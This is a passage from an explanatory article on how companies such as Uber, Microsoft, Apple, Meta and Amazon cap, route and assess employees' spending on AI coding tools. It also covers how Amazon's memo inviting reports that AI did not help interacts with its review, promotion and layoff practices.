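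Uber later set a limit of $1,500 per employee a month, or $18,000 a year. At that limit, tokens for seven engineers would cost $126,000 a year, close to AWS's figure for one developer. By Macdonald's comparison, the tokens would be worth buying if they made each engineer about 14% more productive, because the seven would then do roughly one more person's work. Many estimates from experiments and pilots are above 14%, but they measure tasks or releases, while Macdonald was asking about features that customers would notice.

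Axios also reported that an unnamed company had spent half a billion dollars in a single month after failing to limit employees' use of Claude. The story comes from one AI consultant's account of a client, a detail that retellings often omit. At Ramp's $7,500 per employee, a company would need about 67,000 employees to spend that much. In the same month, Roytburg put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at more than $70 billion a year, so this customer would have accounted for almost 9% of their revenue that month. A huge employer, or one with agents stuck in loops, could perhaps spend that much, but the figure is too uncertain to use as evidence of how much companies waste.

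### Budgets and caps

Other employers have set limits too. The Next Web's *Microsoft tells employees to stop tokenmaxxing, sets division-level AI budgets* reports that every Microsoft division had a cap on token spending as of July. In October, its cloud and AI group cut the monthly limit for individuals from $100,000 to about $10,000, according to BriefTea's *Meta and Microsoft cut employee use of Anthropic's Claude AI*. That month, Apple lowered its daily limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 and was considering $100, while some teams had only $25 (Blake, *AI Spending Cuts Hit Apple and Big Tech Engineers*, 2026; Slashdot, *Apple Is Putting Employees On an AI Budget*, 2026). Constantin lists AT&T and Walmart among the companies capping AI use, and The Information has reported a limit for engineers at Tesla.

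The limits differ enormously. This table assumes 250 working days a year and compares each limit with AWS's $130,000 developer.

| Company | Limit per person | Most a person could spend in a year | Share of a developer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | $1,500 a month | $18,000 | 14% |
| Apple, some engineers | $200 a day | $50,000 | 38% |
| Microsoft, cloud and AI group | About $10,000 a month | $120,000 | 92% |

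Many Microsoft engineers were spending between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars a month, so a $10,000 limit would affect very few of them. It mainly protects the company from a runaway agent or a very heavy user. Uber's limit is low enough to change how ordinary engineers work, since some were already spending more.

A cap limits how much a company spends on AI but doesn't ensure that the money is well spent. The nervous engineer who pads their usage a little to avoid standing out would stay well below any of these limits. Bosworth's star engineer, who spends $200,000 a year, would reach Uber's monthly limit in about three days. If Bosworth is right about him, a flat cap would do little to reduce padding and would mostly restrict the engineers who get the most value from AI.

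The length of time a limit covers also matters. Under Apple's daily limit, an engineer can spend $200 every workday, or about $4,200 a month, on routine tasks. A colleague who needs $600 for one big migration and almost nothing for the rest of the month would have to spread the work over three days. A monthly limit would let her do it at once, though she might also spend whatever was left at the end of the month to avoid having her allowance reduced.

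Accenture's approach leaves more room for judgement. *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment* (Waterschoot, 2026) cites a leaked memo that described a central fund paying $29 per person a month for Claude. Spending above that needs authorisation and comes out of a project's budget. Some employees had been spending as much as $1,000 a month. Accenture denied that it had set a firm limit and said the $29 illustrated one part of how it funds AI.

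Someone running a client project can judge well whether $800 of tokens will save a week of work, and has to find the money if it will. Experiments outside any project are harder to fund this way. Amazon asks engineers in its memo to keep looking for better methods, but $29 would not cover one of the $48 agent runs in the earlier example.

### Cheaper models and in-house tools

Companies can also cut costs by doing the same work with cheaper models. Apple encourages employees to use cheaper models or AI that runs on their own devices. AT&T's software sends each request to a cheaper model when it can, which cut the cost of some advanced tasks by up to 56%, Blake reports. The company wants open-source models to handle 60% to 70% of its requests, up from 40%.

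Savings of that size are plausible. If a company sends 60% of its requests to a model that costs a tenth as much, its bill falls by 54%, which is $540 on 1,000 requests that would have cost $1 each. If the cheaper model fails on a fifth of the requests it gets and the expensive model has to redo them, the saving falls to $420. If an engineer also spends ten minutes noticing and dealing with each of the 120 failures, that takes 20 hours and costs about $1,300 at AWS's rate, so the company would lose money overall despite a much lower AI bill.

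This approach works best where software can check the answer automatically. It also doesn't reduce needless work. An agent that sorts an inbox 144 times a day will still do so on a cheaper model, using the same number of tokens.

Microsoft and Meta have moved staff towards their own tools as well. In May, Microsoft began cancelling Claude Code licences for thousands of engineers in the division that makes Windows and its Office apps. It set a deadline of 30 June and directed them to GitHub Copilot, which it owns. Microsoft said the reason was standardisation, according to The Bridge Chronicle's *Microsoft restricts use of Anthropic’s Claude Code*, while Axios cited a report that cost was also a factor. By October, both companies were trying to reduce staff use of Claude, according to The Information's *Meta and Microsoft Work to Wean Staff Off Anthropic’s Claude*. BriefTea reported that Meta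 had halved the number of staff using Claude Code to about 30,000.

Meta also introduced a new usage target. Maher Saba, a vice president, asked engineers to make at least one code change a week with MetaCode, the company's own coding agent, and to correct its mistakes, The Information reported. Meta uses those corrections to train its models, so unlike most employers, it benefits from the use itself. Using the agent just to meet the target would still be a problem, because careless corrections make poor training material.

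### Judging the work instead

On 1 September, eight weeks before Amazon published its memo, Saba and another executive, Santosh Janardhan, sent Meta's engineers new guidance on performance. 龙 reports that Meta will not use token counts or dashboards of AI adoption to assess an employee's impact. Under the guidance, managers should consider the quality and speed of the work and the difficulty and scope of the problems. Meta also removed references to particular AI tools and instructions to use AI for particular tasks from its description of engineers' careers.

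Amazon and Meta now describe engineers' roles in similar ways, but Meta's rule on measurement is stricter because Amazon's memo does not rule out input metrics.

Meta may have found this easier because AI agents already helped with 93% of its code changes. When nearly everyone uses a tool, a manager learns little from knowing that a particular person uses it. Amazon, by contrast, was still working towards its 80% weekly target in May. Meta's new standard also has a weakness. Speed is easier to measure than quality, so a manager in a hurry may go back to counting code changes.

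Honeycomb, which makes software monitoring tools, chose not to use formal measurement. Its founders asked everyone to try to double their impact with AI within a year, and engineers first asked how the company would measure that. Emily Nakashima, its senior vice president of engineering, told LeadDev that Honeycomb relied on staff to report their own progress. Self-reporting gives nobody a reason to run idle agents, but honest reports can still be wrong, as they were in METR's first experiment.

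Shopify's experience shows why a company might need to check the quality of AI-generated work even if cost isn't a concern. Its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, once told employees that using AI was "a baseline expectation". In September 2026 he complained that some were producing "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review, according to Osmonbekov.

Suppose someone has AI write a six-page proposal in two minutes and sends it to eight people, who each spend 15 minutes finding out that it contains nothing useful. The tokens might cost less than a dollar, but the company loses two hours of its employees' time. The expense is too small to trigger a spending cap, and on a usage leaderboard it would count slightly in the sender's favor. Colleagues know who sends such documents, so a manager could learn more by asking them than by checking a dashboard.

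Lütke can consistently expect people to use AI and object when they use it badly. But when an employer asks only that employees use AI, they have to guess what good use looks like. DORA's *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing* warns that developers with an incentive to maximise output may accept poor AI-written code without reviewing it rigorously, and that leaderboards can make people fear for their jobs.

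### Companies that sell what they ration

Many of these employers profit when people use AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell access to models and the computing power behind them, Nvidia sells the chips, and Meta is developing its own models. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, whose rise in value made up nearly half of Amazon's most recently reported profits as of May, according to Roytburg. Uber, Walmart and AT&T are mainly customers, so they have less reason to exaggerate AI's benefits.

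The analyst Gil Luria described "circular activity" among the large technology companies, which invest in their own suppliers and customers. However, he didn't believe their staff accounted for a disproportionate share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Tokenmaxxing at these companies is therefore unlikely to explain much of the demand for AI.

Their interest in selling AI is a better reason to be careful with their advice. Huang's minimum would benefit Nvidia whether or not it helped engineers. Advice to use less is more believable when it comes from a seller, although Microsoft and Meta were largely cutting back on another company's product. Amazon's warning against tokenmaxxing also goes against its immediate interest, since customers who followed it might buy fewer tokens, but they might also remain customers longer if they avoided a shock like Uber's.

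## Does the memo change what Amazon engineers are rewarded for?

The memo changes what Amazon's engineers can openly say about AI, but not the company's known rules on pay and promotion. An engineer who reports that a tool did not help can now quote some of Amazon's most senior engineers. But the memo also directs managers to the teams that use AI least, and warns that people who neither adopt it nor raise their output are falling behind. Whether an engineer speaks up will probably depend on what she thinks her manager does with the usage figures.

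### Neely's argument

Neely sums up the conflict as "Negative findings are welcomed, and opt-outs are counted." He expects engineers to decide for themselves which of the two affects their careers. If they think it is the opt-out count, they will tell one another, but not their managers, that a tool doesn't work. He says that what leadership hears depends on "what the metrics make safe to say".

Even if nobody lies or wastes tokens, a company can greatly overestimate how well a coding agent works when engineers don't report their failures. Suppose 100 engineers try an agent on the same kind of work, and it helps 60 of them. If all 100 report honestly, the company sees a success rate of 60% and has 40 explanations of what went wrong. If all 60 successes are reported but only ten of the 40 failures are, it sees a success rate of 86%. It might then extend the tool to more teams doing the same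 work, with 30 fewer explanations to help it fix the problem.

Neely credits Amazon with naming this danger in the same document that creates it. That is a little generous, because the memo's warning about targets covers higher costs and more complex software, not missing reports.

He wants to know whether the person reading the adoption figures can tell when a team is resisting AI and when it has found that AI doesn't help with a task. He doesn't object to measuring adoption, and he accepts that someone has to watch the teams with the lowest figures. One way to check a team's report that AI didn't help is to have a colleague who uses AI well spend an afternoon on the same task. If the colleague fails too, the report was probably right.

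### Why a manager should look at low use anyway

Tilo reports that the memo tells managers to understand why the lowest-ranked teams are not using AI effectively, which is how a manager would learn of a real obstacle. Neely's criticism would be more damaging if the memo told managers to push those teams up the ranking. Some engineers will never volunteer a finding because they are new, shy or used to a bad tool, so a company that waited for written reports would hear mostly from confident people. The others may readily explain the problem when asked.

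The memo also requires judgement about heavy users, who have to show that they are delivering more. High usage therefore brings questions, as low usage does.

This is a good defence of asking the question, but it matters who asks. By May, Amazon had limited access to individual usage figures to the employees themselves and their managers, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon employees inflate AI tool usage stats amid workplace pressure*. Hiding the figures from colleagues removes much of the competition, but the manager who can still see them also assesses the engineer's work. Amazon could ask someone else, such as the people who build its AI tools, to look into low use and pass on only the explanation.

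### How Amazon assesses its staff

*Amazon demands proof of productivity from employees, asking for list of accomplishments* (Angelo, 2026) reported that in January 2026 Amazon was asking corporate employees to list three to five accomplishments that reflected their best work. The list is part of a review called Forte, which covers most of Amazon's corporate staff and helps the company decide their pay. Employees have to give specific examples of what they delivered and say how they plan to keep growing. In earlier reviews, Amazon asked gentler questions, such as "When you're at your best, how do you contribute?"

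The new format fits the memo's emphasis on results quite well. An accomplishment can be a project, a goal, an initiative or an improved process, so token use alone would not count. In its internal instructions, Amazon also invites people to include risks they took "even if it didn't lead to the results you hoped for", so a careful report that AI did not help could qualify. But an engineer can list at most five accomplishments, and such a report may look weak next to a colleague's list of five pieces of software that customers use.

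Raises and promotions also depend on a score called Overall Value. Fortune (2025) describes it as a combination of performance, potential and how well someone follows the Leadership Principles. A low score can put an employee on a formal performance improvement plan. Only 5% of employees can get the top grade for the principles, "role model".

The memo could affect pay because it ties its advice to several of the principles Amazon grades people on. Without any new rule, a manager could use Frugality to mark an engineer down for tokenmaxxing, or Learn and Be Curious to mark one down for avoiding AI.

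Promotion depends more directly on the role guideline, because Amazon promotes engineers who already work at the next level, which the guideline describes. If reviewers follow the revised version, candidates will need to show their effect on customers, the business and the team, which would be a change for anyone who had planned to rely on a count of features or code changes.

### Whether AI use counts

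Some parts of Amazon have openly rewarded AI use. In July 2025 Jamie Siminoff, who runs the home-security business Ring and its sister units, told staff that every promotion application must describe how the applicant used AI (Lazarus, 2025, *If Amazon Ring staff want a promotion*). Managers had to show that they were achieving "more with less" while reducing their headcount or keeping it flat. A Ring spokesperson confirmed the policy, which applied only to Siminoff's division.

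Siminoff said, "We're going to promote based on AI," according to Briefly's *Amazon VP says his division is hiring and promoting*. He called promotion "the only real incentive that I can give to a team", because it determines what people earn.

His rule is better than a token count, because applicants have to give examples of projects and describe the results. But applicants are expected to have found AI useful. An engineer who tested AI carefully and found that it didn't help has little to write about, while one who used it for something trivial at least has an example.

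There are similar reports about other divisions, but the evidence is weaker. Asia Business Daily, citing The Information, says reviews for the Supply Chain Optimization Technologies team included a question about how people had used AI to drive innovation and improve the customer's experience. According to a February 2026 report summarised by Slashdot (2026), managers at AWS could see each engineer's AI use on a dashboard and considered adoption when evaluating promotions. The report also cites a survey by the consulting firm Section, in which about 42% of tech workers said their manager expected them to use AI in their daily work, up from 32% eight months earlier.

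A manager could keep Amazon's promise about token statistics and performance reviews, which PYMNTS reported, and still consider an engineer's adoption of AI in promotion decisions. But the effect on careers may be small. Roytburg wrote in May that it wasn't clear usage earned Amazon's staff much more than "brownie points". People who can't tell whether a number matters have some reason to act as if it does, and the memo doesn't remove that uncertainty.

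Rewarding AI use could also hold back the junior engineers who most want to move up. PPC Land describes an Anthropic experiment in which 52 software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Those with AI finished only slightly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz about the concepts they had just applied, against 67% for those who coded by hand. The exercise was short, and people may learn differently over months of real work. But engineers at Amazon's higher grades must understand systems well enough to design them, and a junior engineer could have excellent adoption figures while learning less of what they need for promotion.

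### An engineer whom AI slows down

Imagine an engineer on a team of eight that maintains a 20-year-old program for calculating customs charges. She gives a coding agent ten real tasks. Each would take about four hours by hand but takes five with the agent. The last few take as long as the first few, so the delay isn't just from learning to use the agent. The work is slower because the program's tests run only overnight, on one old server. The agent can't use the results to correct its mistakes until morning, and by then she has to remind herself what it was doing.

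As the memo asks, she writes this down and shows it to her colleagues and her manager. It helps if the manager has used the tools, because "the tests run overnight" could sound like an excuse to someone who has never watched an agent correct its own mistakes. She and her manager work out that a smaller set of tests could run on a laptop. Building it would take her three weeks, or 120 hours, and might cut each task to three hours.

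Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many people do such tasks. If all eight engineers do two a week, the team saves 16 hours a week and recovers the time in less than eight weeks. If only she does them, it takes 60 weeks, and the tools may be very different by then. The memo's advice results in a sensible decision either way. If the whole team does these tasks, her report leads to more use of AI. If only she does, she should probably carry on by hand and try again when a better agent comes out.

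Her figures could look bad even while she does what the memo asks. Here is how they might look if she builds the tests.

| Figure | What the dashboard shows | The reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Among the lowest in the division | The agent can't run the old tests |
| Weekly AI use | Several weeks with none | She is faster by hand until the new tests are ready |
| Code changes | Fewer than last quarter | She spent three weeks on the tests |

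By these numbers, she has neither taken up AI nor raised her output, so she matches the memo's description of someone falling behind. Her manager knows that description is wrong but may also have a target to meet. If the director applies Amazon's goal of more than 80% weekly use to each team, two engineers who skip a week bring this team down to 75%. Even a manager who fully accepts her explanation could fix that most easily by asking one of them to put a question to Kiro every Monday.

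A count could also harm her later. If her manager moves to another job, the new manager may see a year of low figures without having heard the explanation for them. In a division with a rule like Siminoff's, she might have no successful AI project to put in a promotion application, unless the new tests produced one in time. Amazon could prevent much of this by attaching her written finding to her figures, so that anyone who saw the figures would also see the reason for them.

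### Jassy's messages and the job cuts

Engineers will read the memo alongside what Andy Jassy has told them about their jobs. In June 2025 he described AI agents as "teammates" that would help employees "focus less on rote work", according to Angelo. He also said AI would reduce Amazon's workforce by making the company more efficient, Lazarus reports. The following month, *Andy Jassy says Amazon has chosen to ’embrace’ AI* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quoted his promise that AI "will make all our teammates' jobs more enjoyable". All of this could come true, but more enjoyable jobs would mainly benefit the employees who keep them.

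Amazon then announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, together nearly 9% of the roughly 350,000 corporate employees it had before the cuts. People Matters reports that, according to official layoff notices, mid-level engineers (SDE IIs) made up a notable share of departures.

Amazon said it was reducing bureaucracy, not replacing engineers with AI. Angelo reports that after the October announcement, Jassy said the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least" and gave "culture" as the reason. His "not right now" leaves open that AI could drive later cuts.

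None of these accounts suggests that Amazon chose whom to dismiss by how much AI they used. But the cuts make candour feel riskier. An engineer who reports that AI slows her down may gain a little credit for good judgement. If she thinks there is even a 2% chance that the report will count against her in the next round of cuts, she may decide the credit isn't worth the risk and keep quiet, even if the real chance is far lower.

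### The HR chief's 100,000 lines

Beth Galetti cited her 100,000 lines of code as an achievement in a post under her own name nine weeks before the memo came out. PPC Land points out that she didn't say what period the total covered, how the lines were counted, or whether they included code she later threw away.

Her post also gave a better example, a contest to build something useful with AI that more than 1,500 people in her organisation entered. One of them built a program, possibly quite a short one, that replaced a manual process of nearly four hours with an automatic check that takes a second. Amazon says this saves tens of thousands of hours a year. Saving 20,000 hours would require about 5,000 checks a year, which is believable at a company of Amazon's size.

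Galetti also announced the job cuts to staff, and employees may well listen for hints about what the head of HR admires. Terkowitz's introduction has a weaker version of the same problem. His evidence that AI doesn't define an engineer's output comes from Amazon's "most prolific engineers", a phrase that singles out engineers by how much they produce.

### What Amazon stands to gain

Amazon has commercial reasons both to encourage AI use and to discourage waste. It pays for the computing its engineers use, and it may lose more in sales of that computing than it spends on electricity. Roytburg reports that large technology companies have been telling investors that customers use their AI chips as fast as the companies can install them. If that is true at Amazon, an agent that sorts an inbox all night takes up capacity that Amazon could have sold.

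Amazon also sells Kiro and Amazon Quick, its general work assistant, to other companies. Its own engineers are a useful advertisement for both, so Amazon would not want to publish a long list of cases in which AI failed to help them. But the list would be valuable inside the company. If engineers reported that Kiro struggles with old programs and slow tests, the Kiro team would know what to fix, and plenty of customers have the same problems. Amazon therefore has a stronger business reason than most employers to want honest findings, even if it prefers to keep them private.

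In his introduction, Terkowitz offers Amazon's vision of the engineer's role as a model for customers. Customers can easily copy the advice, but the memo doesn't include the review forms, promotion decisions and dashboards that will determine how Amazon's own engineers respond to it. A company that tells staff to report failures while promoting people for their AI use should expect few reports.

### How engineers and the press reacted

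The line about findings and failings spread most widely. Willison (2026), a software developer, quoted that passage on his blog without comment the day after the memo came out. Press articles led with different parts of the memo. Tilo, writing for HR managers, opened with the admission that the metrics are flawed and the advice that they remain appropriate for thinking about careers. Osmonbekov, writing for a business magazine, opened with the call to use AI judiciously and mentioned the continued use of adoption metrics near the end. Depending on which article they read, engineers could have come away with different ideas of what Amazon wants.

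Few Amazon engineers seem to have responded to the memo publicly under their own names. Earlier comments from employees were mostly anonymous and often sour. In June, *Sloppenheimer* (Maiberg, 2026) described a channel on Slack, a workplace messaging service, where Amazon staff shared memes about the company's AI tools. They called the tools' output "slop" and joked about Amazon's failed attempt to motivate people to use AI effectively. People who make such memes are not a fair sample of Amazon's engineers, since those whose tools work well have little reason to make them.

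The channel resembles what Neely predicts, though it predates the memo. Employees were sharing complaints with one another, but a meme seldom records which tool failed, on what code, or why. A manager who wanted the kind of finding the memo describes could ask the people in that channel what had happened, but would first have to convince them that their answers wouldn't affect their next review.
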